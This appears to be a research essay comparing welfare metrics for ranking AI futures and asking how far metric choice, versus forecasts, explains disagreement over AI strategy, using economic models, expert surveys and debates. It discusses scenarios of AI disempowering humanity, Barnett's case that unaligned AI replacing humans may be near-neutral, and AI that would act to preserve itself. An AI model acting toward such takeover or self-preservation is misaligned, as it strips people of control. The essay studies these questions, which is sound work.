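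A similar dilemma arises when population size varies. Rules that add up transformed welfare lead to either the repugnant conclusion or the very sadistic conclusion. Maximin and the average both lead to a reversed repugnant conclusion, in which a single person with a slightly better life ranks above any number of people with excellent lives.

Asheim and Zuber avoid the problem by giving up replication invariance and weighting people by their rank. In one version, the worst-off person has a weight of 1, the next β, the next β², and so on, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9, the weights cannot add up to more than 10, however many people there are. If we treat each group in the example as one person and leave welfare untransformed, the dictatorship scores about 221, tool AI 147, the frozen future 37 and disempowerment 10. Adding more digital minds with a welfare of 1 could never raise disempowerment's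 score above 10.

This ranking will appeal to people who dislike both tyrannies, but the rule has drawbacks. Disempowerment scores about 93 before the digital minds are added, so under this rule, adding trillions of lives worth living makes it far worse. Adding them also moves the better-off groups so far up the ranks that those groups get almost no weight, and the score would hardly change if the groups at 9, 25 and 100 all fell to 1.

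Asheim and Zuber's approach avoids the two tyrannies, but they acknowledge that it makes unaffected people relevant, including the dead. The Egyptology objection therefore applies to it too.

### How much of the achievable value?

The metrics can also compare each future with the best one people could reach. "No Easy Eutopia" (2025), an essay in Forethought's "Better Futures" series, argues that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value, unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes.

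Moorhouse and MacAskill use a "common-sense utopia" as an example of a future that is nearly ideal on some moral views but not on others. Suppose this utopia has 105 groups, all with a welfare level of 100, the level of the best-off fifth under disempowerment. The average is 100 and the total is 10,500. But if the resources of other galaxies could support a million groups at the same level, the achievable total is 100 million, and this utopia reaches about 0.01% of it.

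That verdict assumes that value is unbounded and grows in proportion to resources, as on the total metric. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling. Suppose a future with total welfare T has a value of T/(T + 1,000), which has a ceiling of 1. The common-sense utopia then reaches 91% of the ceiling, and filling a million times as much space could add only another 9 percentage points. The dictatorship reaches 72%, tool AI 62% and the frozen future 30%. The ranking is the same as on the total metric, because value rises whenever total welfare does.

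Some bounded views are harder to satisfy because they count good and bad things separately, with a ceiling on each. Suppose a vast civilisation contains 1,000,000 units of good and 10,000 units of bad. If we subtract first and then apply the formula, it reaches 99.9% of the ceiling. If we apply the formula to each and then subtract, it reaches only about 9%, because both the good and the bad are close to their ceilings. Forethought's essay raises concerns about threats for this reason. Someone could extort concessions by threatening to create something that others consider terrible, and on these views, carrying out even a few such threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future.

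Unbounded views also make the target narrow because even people who want as much happiness as possible have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Today they can agree on curing diseases and ending poverty, but with far more advanced technology, one person's ideal use of a galaxy might look almost worthless to another.

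Trade could help when each side can give up something the other values more. People with common-sense values might turn the Milky Way into their utopia and leave the other reachable galaxies to total utilitarians. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. A minority that cares about digital minds could also pay others to treat them well, if good treatment cost little. People with unbounded views who want the same resources for different purposes have much less to gain from trade.

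MacAskill now estimates that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%. A future with a low percentage can still be good for the people in it. In the common-sense utopia, everyone has a welfare of 100, whatever fraction of the possible total that represents.

### Would an AI civilisation be worth as much?

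If the best futures are such a narrow target, humans aren't obviously more likely than AI systems to reach it. Part of Barnett's case for speed relies on the claim that an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as the human one it would replace. He argues that unaligned AI, by which he means AI that doesn't share human preferences, isn't clearly bad under total utilitarianism, because satisfied preferences or happy experiences count equally, whoever has them.

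Barnett considers two reasons why aligned AI might still lead to more welfare, and finds neither strong: aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to create happy beings on purpose. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, and leading theories of it don't require biology. Companies would also choose AI designs mainly for efficiency, whether or not the AI was aligned.

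Few humans are total utilitarians about creating happy beings. Most people want to preserve wild habitats, many want small families, and humans create billions of animals mainly to eat them. AI trained on human writing might share our moral concepts without sharing all of these preferences. Barnett concludes that, on a total utilitarian view, the value of aligning AI is uncertain and plausibly close to neutral, which is a weaker claim than that unaligned AI would be good.

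One critic replies that most value would come from whoever deliberately tries to create it. Suppose a civilisation has enough computing power for 10,000 groups of working minds, each group producing one unit of welfare. It sets aside 1% of that power for minds designed to have wonderful lives, which produce 1,000 times as much welfare as workers would with the same computing power. Those minds yield 100,000 units, and the remaining workers yield 9,900. The important question is then who would set aside the 1%. Barnett answers that an AI might give itself wonderful experiences for selfish reasons, and that these would count just as much. But selfish beings have little reason to create many others, and *Convergence and Compromise* warns that they might create digital servants with poor lives.

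Another critic uses a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An AI that weights all human values equally gives yours a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI that draws its values at random gives yours an expected weight of one in a million, however many it draws. Barnett objects that the next generation of humans may also have different values, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The critic expects to have much more in common with future humans than with AI. That seems right, but how much more depends on how closely AI trained on human data would resemble us.

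The same critic doubts that AI would need pleasure and pain. Animals learn and act with the same brain, so pain may be useful for teaching them what to avoid. In the usual method of training AI, a separate process adjusts the system, and the system never experiences the penalty. This is a reason to take the row with no digital welfare seriously, though it is speculative.

Forethought's essay gives some support to both sides. In it, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. Either hardly anyone would converge on it, or something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments, would lead many kinds of minds, possibly including AI, to it. This weakens the case that humans in particular would reach it. But they also think a civilisation is unlikely to reach the best futures if nobody in it is trying to, so a future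 that produces welfare only as a by-product would probably miss most of what it could achieve.

Some people would object to AIs replacing humans even if the AI civilisation had as much welfare as the human one. Barnett thinks many of them value the survival of the human species for its own sake, and he rejects that view as speciesist. He agrees that alignment is clearly valuable for people alive today, since an AI that shares their preferences would try to keep them alive. Someone who values the species itself might delay a cure for ageing by a century to make extinction one percentage point less likely. The survival of the species alone would not justify that choice under any metric in the table, because they all count only the welfare of individuals.

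## Do different rankings lead to different strategies?

A different ranking of futures matters in practice only if it leads to a different choice of strategy. To see when it does, take the four original scenarios for people alive today, with no transfers under disempowerment, and score extinction as 0 for everyone. Now suppose there are three strategies:

| Strategy | Tool AI | Frozen AI | Dictatorship | Disempowerment | Extinction |
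|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralise AI in one project | 0% | 0% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Restrict AI to controllable tools | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Leave AI to the market | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

These probabilities, like the welfare levels, are invented. If futures are scored by median welfare, for example, centralising has an expected score of 0.5 × 25 + 0.2 × 9 = 14.3.

| Strategy | Average | Median | Worst-off | Square root, ex post |
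|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralise | 14.9 | 14.3 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Restrict | 12.7 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 16.4 |
| Leave to the market | 21.8 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 |

Each strategy comes first on at least one metric. On the average, median and worst-off metrics, the best strategy is also the one most likely to bring about the best scenario. On the square-root score, however, the dictatorship is the best scenario but restriction is the best strategy, because centralising ends in extinction 30% of the time. So a prioritarian and someone who cares only about the worst-off can disagree about the best future and still support the same policy.

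Restriction's lead on the square-root score is small, and the market would move ahead if restriction carried a 2.5% extinction risk of its own. The lead also depends on using the ex post rule. The ex ante rule requires knowing each person's position in each scenario. If everyone keeps the same rank in every scenario, centralising scores 18.0, the market 17.9 and restriction 17.2. Restriction drops from first to last, although the facts and the strength of priority are the same.

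### When the risk is high

Suppose the extinction risk is 60% both for centralising (with 30% dictatorship and 10% disempowerment) and for the market (with 40% disempowerment).

| Strategy | Average | Median | Worst-off | Square root, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralise | 8.4 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Restrict | 12.7 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 16.4 |
| Leave to the market | 10.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 8.0 |

Restriction now ranks first on all four metrics and under the ex ante rule. People who accept these probabilities would still rank the four scenarios differently, but they would have no reason to disagree about strategy. In this example, the choice of metric affects strategy only for people who think the risk is fairly low.

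How low the extinction risk must be depends on the metric. The next table holds restriction fixed and varies the extinction risk of the other two strategies. If centralising doesn't end in extinction, the ratio of the chance of dictatorship to the chance of disempowerment stays at five to two, as in the original gamble.

| Metric | Centralising beats restriction if its extinction risk is below | The market beats restriction if its extinction risk is below |
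|---|---|---|
| Average | 41% | 53% |
| Median | 43% | never |
| Worst-off | never | never |
| Square root, ex post | 21% | 18% |

The agreement at high risk also depends on how much there is to gain. In Bostrom's model, a successful launch makes people's remaining lives 35 times as long. Suppose everyone's welfare in the dictatorship and under disempowerment were m times as high as in the example, while tool AI and the frozen future stayed the same. Even with a 60% extinction risk, restriction would lose its lead once m passed 1.2 on the average, 1.4 on the median, 4.8 on the worst-off metric and 5.2 on the square-root score. With m at 35, restriction would come last on all four. People would then disagree again about the best strategy, because the market would come first on the average and centralising would come first on the other three.

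This happens because a 40% chance of an enormous gain has a higher expected value than a safe but modest one. The worst-off metric doesn't prevent this if the worst-off share in the gain. If only the best-off group in each of those two scenarios became 35 times as well off, restriction would still rank higher on the median and worst-off metrics, and the market would rank higher on the other two.

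### What economic models maximise

Economists have studied a simpler version of this choice. They ask how much extinction risk a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker acting for everyone, would accept in return for faster growth.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024) is an early example. Its planner adds up everyone's welfare, and everyone has the same consumption. In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The planner should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). In the United States, a year of life is now worth about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption of around $40,000.

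How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare (logarithmic utility), the planner uses AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If Jones instead sets the curvature of the utility function to 2, extra consumption loses value faster and welfare has a ceiling. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner doesn't start in either case, because the ratio falls to five and a year of life is already worth six.

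*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, uses a similar planner, who maximises the discounted welfare from humanity's consumption over time. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If an AI takes over and shares human goals, growth could reach 30%. In the paper's preferred case, with a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. The planner accepts certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away.

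Jones also has a version in which all the risk comes at once, which makes the two papers easier to compare. The 10% growth columns are from Jones, and the 30% growth column is from *The Economics of p(doom)*.

| Curvature | Highest risk accepted, 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | not given | 0.28% |
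| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | not given |

Longer lives make a large difference because the ceiling limits the benefit of extra consumption but not of extra years. This is also why Bostrom's planner accepts so much risk.

Oddly, with a curvature of 2, the planner accepts far less risk for 30% growth than for 10%, because the papers differ in how good they assume life already is. With a curvature of 1.5, welfare in *The Economics of p(doom)* is 2 × (1 − 1/√C), where C is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is worth nothing. The published thresholds imply that C is about 47,000 today. That puts welfare within half a percent of its maximum, so even unlimited growth could add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With the same formula, setting C to 16 lowers this ratio to six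 and raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

So the paper's most cautious results depend heavily on one setting unrelated to the choice of metric. Whether the planner maximises total or average welfare matters little by comparison. As long as AI doesn't affect population growth, switching from average to total welfare only lowers the effective discount rate, and lowering that rate from 3% to 1% reduces the accepted risk from 0.28% to 0.22%.

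### Whom the representative person leaves out

When everyone has the same consumption, the average, median and worst-off person are equally well off. These models therefore can't show any disagreement between the three metrics.

Jones does point out that the extinction risk people should accept in exchange for growth depends on their income. With a curvature of 2, someone with average American consumption should accept 10% growth if the yearly extinction risk is below 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much should accept a risk of up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. Poor people gain more welfare from the same percentage growth, so a planner focused on the median or worst-off person could be more willing to gamble than one focused on the average.

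But the formula fails at low incomes. It implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is absurd, since many people in poor countries live on less and value their lives. A function fitted to the average American is a bad guide to how much risk the world's poorest people should accept.

The result also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. Someone whose consumption doesn't grow has no reason to accept any risk for the sake of growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* gives some idea of how unequal the gains could be. It cites US Gini coefficients (0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything) of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of public stocks. As income shifts from wages to capital, its distribution should become more like that of ownership.

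*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) separates ordinary households from the owners of private AI companies. In its main calibration, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the households' share, so their consumption falls by a quarter. If households start with 80 units and owners with 20, households end up with 60 and owners with 90. A ranking by average consumption would favor this outcome, though households would be right to object to it.

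The paper argues that households that can't insure themselves against such a loss may block AI development even when it would be good overall. Chen notes in the preface that this result holds only if there is no extinction risk. (AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline.) Even very wasteful transfers could replace the missing insurance. In the example above, returning households to 80 takes 20 units. If half of every transfer were lost, owners would have to give up 40 and would still have 50, more than twice what they started with.

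Growiec and Prettner leave out inequality aversion and say that this makes their estimate of the danger conservative. That is right if the gains go mostly to rich people, because inequality aversion would give those gains less weight. If growth reached the poor, giving them priority could make the gamble look better.

Growiec and Prettner also doubt that anything like their planner will make the decision. A few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make it, and they suspect these people are unusually willing to take existential risks. In the running example, if everyone keeps the same rank, three of the five groups do better in expectation under restriction than under the market, even at the lower extinction risk. The two best-off groups do better under the market, and the decision-makers are likely to be in one of those two groups.

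### Actions that several metrics support

Some actions, most obviously lowering the risk of extinction, look good even if people disagree about which future is best. In the example, all four scenarios score above zero on every metric, so moving probability from extinction to any of them raises every score.

Safety research can be worth a lot of money even if we give no weight to future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending works. In the full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. For comparison, Jones estimates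 that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

But whether the metrics agree about safety spending depends on who pays. Suppose the spending would cut the market's extinction risk from 20% to 19%. If the best-off group pays, the spending lowers none of the metrics as long as it costs less than 1.7 of that group's 100 units. If every group pays the same amount, the spending raises the worst-off metric only if each pays less than about 0.012 units. The worst-off group has a welfare of just 1, so an extra percentage point of survival is worth very little to it.

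Guaranteeing transfers in advance is another candidate. If disempowerment came with the nearly equal shares from earlier (25, 25, 25, 25, 36), no strategy's score would fall on any metric. At the original 20% extinction risk, the market would come first on all four metrics, so agreement between metrics doesn't always favour caution. At a 60% risk, restriction would come first on three, but the market would win on the worst-off metric, by 10 to 8.2, because a 40% chance of 25 is worth more than what restriction offers the bottom group. These results depend on transfers that people could still rely on after losing their influence, which would be hard to guarantee.

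There is also a case for reducing inequality now. *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (Schmidt and Juijn, 2021) examines whether reducing income inequality within rich countries would help over the short, medium and very long term. The short-term case is the strongest. Doubling a household's income seems to raise life satisfaction by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, whether the household starts with $10,000 or $80,000. A given sum would therefore raise life satisfaction about eight times as much in the poorer household.

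The medium-term evidence on inequality is mixed. A study of rich countries found that inequality slows growth, especially when the bottom 40% fall behind, but earlier studies were about evenly split on whether it slows growth or speeds it up. The very long-term case is more speculative. Inequality might weaken public institutions and make politics more polarised, which could raise the risk of war or of a careless race to build AI. But rich donors pay for much of the research on existential risk. Schmidt and Juijn think moderate redistribution would leave enough of these donors, and conclude that less inequality probably makes extinction less likely.

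They also argue that prioritarians should agree, since poorer people benefit and the stakes are so high. The policy also does well on the person-affecting metric, at least in the short term, because the people who benefit are already alive. It is less certain to raise the median, which can fall if people in the middle pay for the redistribution.

*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, suggests looking for problems that matter for both present and future generations. Its example is unemployment, which causes suffering today and might also destabilise politics enough to produce a lasting totalitarian regime. Someone unsure how much weight future generations deserve could work on unemployment for either reason.

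### Choosing without a favourite metric

Where the metrics still rank strategies differently, someone who isn't sure which metric is right needs another way to choose. The same guide warns against simply following the theory one finds most plausible. One alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting each theory's score for an option by how likely one thinks the theory is to be right, then choosing the option with the highest total.

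The scores are hard to combine because they come in different units. Suppose someone gives each of the four metrics a 25% chance of being right and uses the original probabilities for the three strategies. The table shows the result for several ways of expressing the scores, none of which changes how any single metric ranks the strategies.

| How the scores are expressed | Centralise | Restrict | Market |
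|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| Square-root score divided by the number of groups | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Total welfare in place of average welfare | 26.4 | 24.3 | 33.2 |
| Each metric rescaled to run from 0 (worst strategy) to 1 (best) | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Each strategy ranks first at least once. The last row is the most defensible of the four because it gives every metric the same range, so no metric dominates just because its numbers are bigger. But the range depends on which options are compared. If we add a fourth option that is certain to kill everyone, which nobody would choose, restriction still ranks first, but the market falls from second to third.

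Without such rescaling, the total metric can dominate once future people count. If the future could hold 10,000 times as many people as are alive today, even a 1% credence in the total metric can outweigh everything else. Schmidt and Juijn accept this and use it to answer people who reject the total view. The argument is uncomfortable because someone who is 99% sure that the total metric is wrong would still act almost entirely on it.

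A moral parliament is meant to avoid this. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain and vote. With four equal delegations and the original probabilities, restriction beats the market by three votes to one and ties with centralising, and centralising ties with the market. Voting leaves two of the three comparisons tied, but bargaining might settle more. Delegates for average welfare might accept restriction now in return for a promise to lift it once the extinction risk has fallen far enough. They would prefer this to permanent restriction, and the other delegates would lose little if the risk really had fallen. However, the parliament has no natural rule for when to stop bargaining, and the deal only works if someone will keep the promise to lift the restriction.

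A more modest approach is to report the results for several metrics without choosing between them, which at least shows what a recommendation depends on. For example, the market no longer leads on average welfare if the best-off group under disempowerment has a welfare below about 43 instead of 100. Economic models could also report several metrics, but they would need both a welfare metric and a distribution of consumption. So far, Growiec and Prettner have not combined the two. *The Economics of p(doom)* measures welfare but does not model how consumption is distributed. Their paper with Maciej Szkróbka, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, models this distribution but does not specify how much inequality matters.

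## How much disagreement in AI safety comes from welfare metrics?

Two people who recommend different AI strategies may be using different welfare metrics, or they may expect different things to happen. To separate these explanations, we could first give both people the same forecasts but let each keep their own metric, then give both the same metric but let each keep their own forecasts. If most disagreements persist in the first case but not the second, they come mainly from metrics.

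No study appears to have run this test on people who work on AI safety. The three strategies from the previous section show what it might find. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Imagine 12 people who each combine one of these estimates with one of four metrics. Each treats the estimate as the extinction risk both of centralising AI and of leaving it to the market, while restriction carries no such risk. They would choose:

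| Metric | Risk of 0% | Risk of 50% | Risk of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Market | Market | Restrict |
| Median | Centralise | Restrict | Restrict |
| Worst-off | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Square root, ex post | Centralise | Restrict | Restrict |

Among pairs who share neither an estimate nor a metric, 22 of 36 (61%) choose different strategies. That falls to 8 of 18 (44%) among pairs who share an estimate and 6 of 12 (50%) among pairs who share a metric, so metrics and estimates matter about equally in this group.

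But suppose the three estimates were 0%, 10% and 20%. Then 15 of the 18 pairs who share an estimate would still disagree, while no pair who share a metric would disagree. If all the estimates were 60% or higher, everyone would choose restriction. How much of the disagreement metrics can explain therefore depends on whom we ask. It can be all of it or about half, and in some groups there is no disagreement to explain.

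### What opposing experts argue about

The closest thing to a measurement is *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; updated September 2026), which used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, and sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims, and evaluations of what is desirable.

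For three debates, the models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from other speakers and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They counted a disagreement as a "root" if settling the pair's other disagreements wouldn't remove it. The table gives the average share of each type, and the rest are disagreements about definitions.

| Debate | Cause and effect | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
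|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The 11% covers values of every kind, but it may not be an upper limit for welfare metrics because it could miss some disagreements about them. Speakers left about 42% of their evaluative premises unstated, and the models were meant to fill in whatever an argument needed to make sense. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. However, "AI will make people richer, so it is good" makes sense without specifying which people, so a model would probably not add that detail.

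The study also compares optimists with pessimists, rather than comparing people who favour different strategies. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. No welfare metric can settle either question. The choice of metric matters only when someone with a view about the risk has to decide what to do.

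In the jobs debate, the disagreement between Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio comes much closer to a dispute about metrics. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Dalio thinks automation is beneficial on average but wants an urgent plan for the people it displaces. Two of their four root disagreements are causal, about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help. The other two concern values, including whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action. Someone who ranks futures by average welfare could easily disagree about that with someone who gives priority to the badly off.

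Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs on existential risk but only 37% of pairs on jobs. In the other 63% of job pairs, one person could consistently hold both conclusions. We would see this if optimists were thinking of average income and pessimists of displaced workers, but also if they were thinking of different decades or occupations. Koçak and colleagues don't separate these possibilities.

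### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in spring 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group had 11 experts in the field. The sceptical group had two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

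Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Different short-term forecasts don't explain much of it either. One of the best questions that would be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

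Rosenberg and colleagues attribute more of the gap to long-term forecasts. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how likely AI systems are to develop goals that lead to human extinction, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different views about evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something this new.

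Koçak and colleagues cite this project as further evidence that moral conflict isn't the main cause of disagreement, because unstated values had months to emerge. But the participants were estimating the probability of a defined event, which shouldn't depend on their welfare metrics. The project does show that people's estimates can differ by a factor of more than 100 without any difference in metrics.

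It also shows that the choice of metric can change how much a factual disagreement matters. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and a large fall in well-being. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave them 30%. For the period before 2100, the estimates were 35% and 7.6%. Someone who counts only people alive today will care mostly about the estimates for before 2100, where the concerned group's figure is almost five times the sceptics'. Someone who counts everyone who will ever live will also care about the thousand-year estimates, on which the groups nearly agree.

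Even a large difference in probability doesn't always lead to different policies. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both are much too high. These views predate most of the AI systems in use today, so the estimates may well have changed.

### What surveys say about values

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, that others overstated catastrophic risks, and that AGI should arrive fairly soon. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would try to preserve itself, and wanted more caution.

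The survey's one question about whose welfare counts was whether some AIs, now or in the future, might be "moral patients", beings whose welfare we should care about. Among respondents, 57% agreed and 21% disagreed, and their answers had little correlation with their other beliefs. So whether to include digital minds in a welfare metric doesn't seem to separate the two camps. Field also reports similar support across professions, but this is less convincing because safety researchers averaged 4.29 on a five-point scale and industry professionals 3.21. The sample had only about ten safety researchers, however. The survey had no question about how to combine the welfare of different people.

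Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. But familiarity with this idea correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, explaining about 5% of the variation. The survey also gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them about the dangers of technology. None clearly changed people's views. This is weak evidence that shared information wouldn't help, since a few minutes of reading provides much less information than a shared set of forecasts would. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

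AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers values more directly. It reports on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and another of about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Effective altruists placed more value on compassion, and alignment researchers more on liberty. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development.

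About a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that causes aimed at the long-term future should be the movement's main focus, but they predicted that more than 40% would. They also overestimated how promising a cause their peers considered AI risk. If people misjudge how much their colleagues care about future generations, they may also misjudge which welfare metrics those colleagues' arguments rely on.

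Effective altruists may also differ from the public. *Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism* compared 119 of them with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 people from the general population. The effective altruists cared more about helping everyone impartially than the general population did, and were more willing than the organ donors to harm a few people to benefit many. If people in AI safety share these values, welfare metrics could explain less of the disagreement within the field and more of its disagreement with everyone else.

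Direct evidence about the public is scarce. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and debate about AI risk. People who attend such an event aren't typical, and the question combined extinction with "severe disempowerment". Someone who ranks futures by average welfare might consider extinction a disaster and disempowerment the best result available, so two people who gave the same estimate could still disagree deeply.

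### The Existential Choices debate

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate about whether to help the long-term future by lowering the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. Users marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed that lowering the chance of extinction was the better use of extra effort, as Tremlett (2025) explains in *Announcing*. A user's position on the scale doesn't show the reason for it, but many users added an explanation.

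Participants identified a crux about metrics, which is whether value grows in proportion to resources. To see why this matters, suppose the extinction risk is 20% and a project could cut it to 19%. That raises the expected value of the future by 1.25%, so a project that made surviving futures 1.25% better would do equally well. If value has a ceiling and we are already on course for 91% of it, as in the earlier common-sense utopia example, the second project would have to close about an eighth of the remaining gap. If value has no ceiling and we are on course for 0.01% of what is achievable, there is far more room for improvement.

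Even if the future could be better, people may not know how to improve it. Buck, one of the voters, thought increasing the value of good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction, but much less tractable. So two people who both think value grows with resources can vote differently because they disagree about what a project could achieve.

By my count, about four of the 25 voters who explained their votes in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) relied mainly on a view about welfare. One was a negative utilitarian, for whom only reducing suffering matters in itself, and another placed no value on lives that might never exist. Two more combined such a view with other reasons. Most of the rest wrote about tractability, how good the future was likely to be, or what the statement meant.

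Voters interpreted "our" extinction differently. A footnote defined it as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, so an AI that killed all humans but survived them would not count as extinction. One voter ignored the footnote because it changed the meaning of the term so much. Owen Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, treated most work on AI risk as a way to improve the futures in which "we" survive, even if all humans die. People with the same forecasts and the same metric could therefore end up on opposite sides, so a swap test would also have to hold definitions constant.

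### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

Bostrom's argument for accepting a large extinction risk openly depends on counting only people alive today, so it should be a good place to find disagreement about metrics. The main objections sort roughly as follows:

| Objection | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The loss of future generations should count | Metric |
| The same reasoning would have let earlier generations gamble with humanity's survival | Metric |
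| Most people might not get the new medicine | Facts |
| AI could leave people in permanent servitude | Facts |
| Medicine might extend lives without superintelligence | Facts |
| People alive today care about their descendants | Facts about what people want |
| The model would permit killing 97% of people | Limits on what we may do to people |
| The people at risk haven't consented | Limits on what we may do to people |
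| Readers will remember the conclusion and forget the assumptions | Presentation |

Only two of the nine objections are about the metric, and someone who fully accepts it can still make the other seven. Counting objections doesn't show how much each one matters, but a version of the swap test in Bostrom's basic timing model does.

Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. Suppose also that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year until a successful launch ends them. For the impersonal view, assume that the future is so long that a delay costs almost nothing except this added danger. The best delays are then:

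| Metric | AI risk today of 20% | AI risk today of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 8 months | 14 years |
| Impersonal | 29 years | 42 years |

Changing the welfare metric moves the best launch date by about 28 years, while raising today's risk from 20% to 80% moves it by about 13 years. So the metric matters more here, even though most of the objections aren't about it.

But that result depends on other facts. If the other dangers had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, the impersonal delays would drop to 8 and 21 years. A more realistic yearly death rate of just under 0.8% would raise the person-affecting delay at 20% risk from 8 months to about 11 years, which alone would remove more than a third of the gap between the metrics.

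### Trust, interests and other values

Trust in institutions can affect strategy even when people agree about the technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. Trust also affects which remedy looks safe. Two people who care most about the worst-off may disagree about a centralised AI project because only one expects its leaders to be kind.

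Financial interests may also contribute to the disagreement. In Field's survey, industry professionals agreed more than safety researchers that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 versus 1.57 on the five-point scale). Both groups have a financial reason to hold their views, since one is paid to build AI and the other to prevent disasters. But people also choose jobs that fit their beliefs, so the difference doesn't show whether the job or the belief came first.

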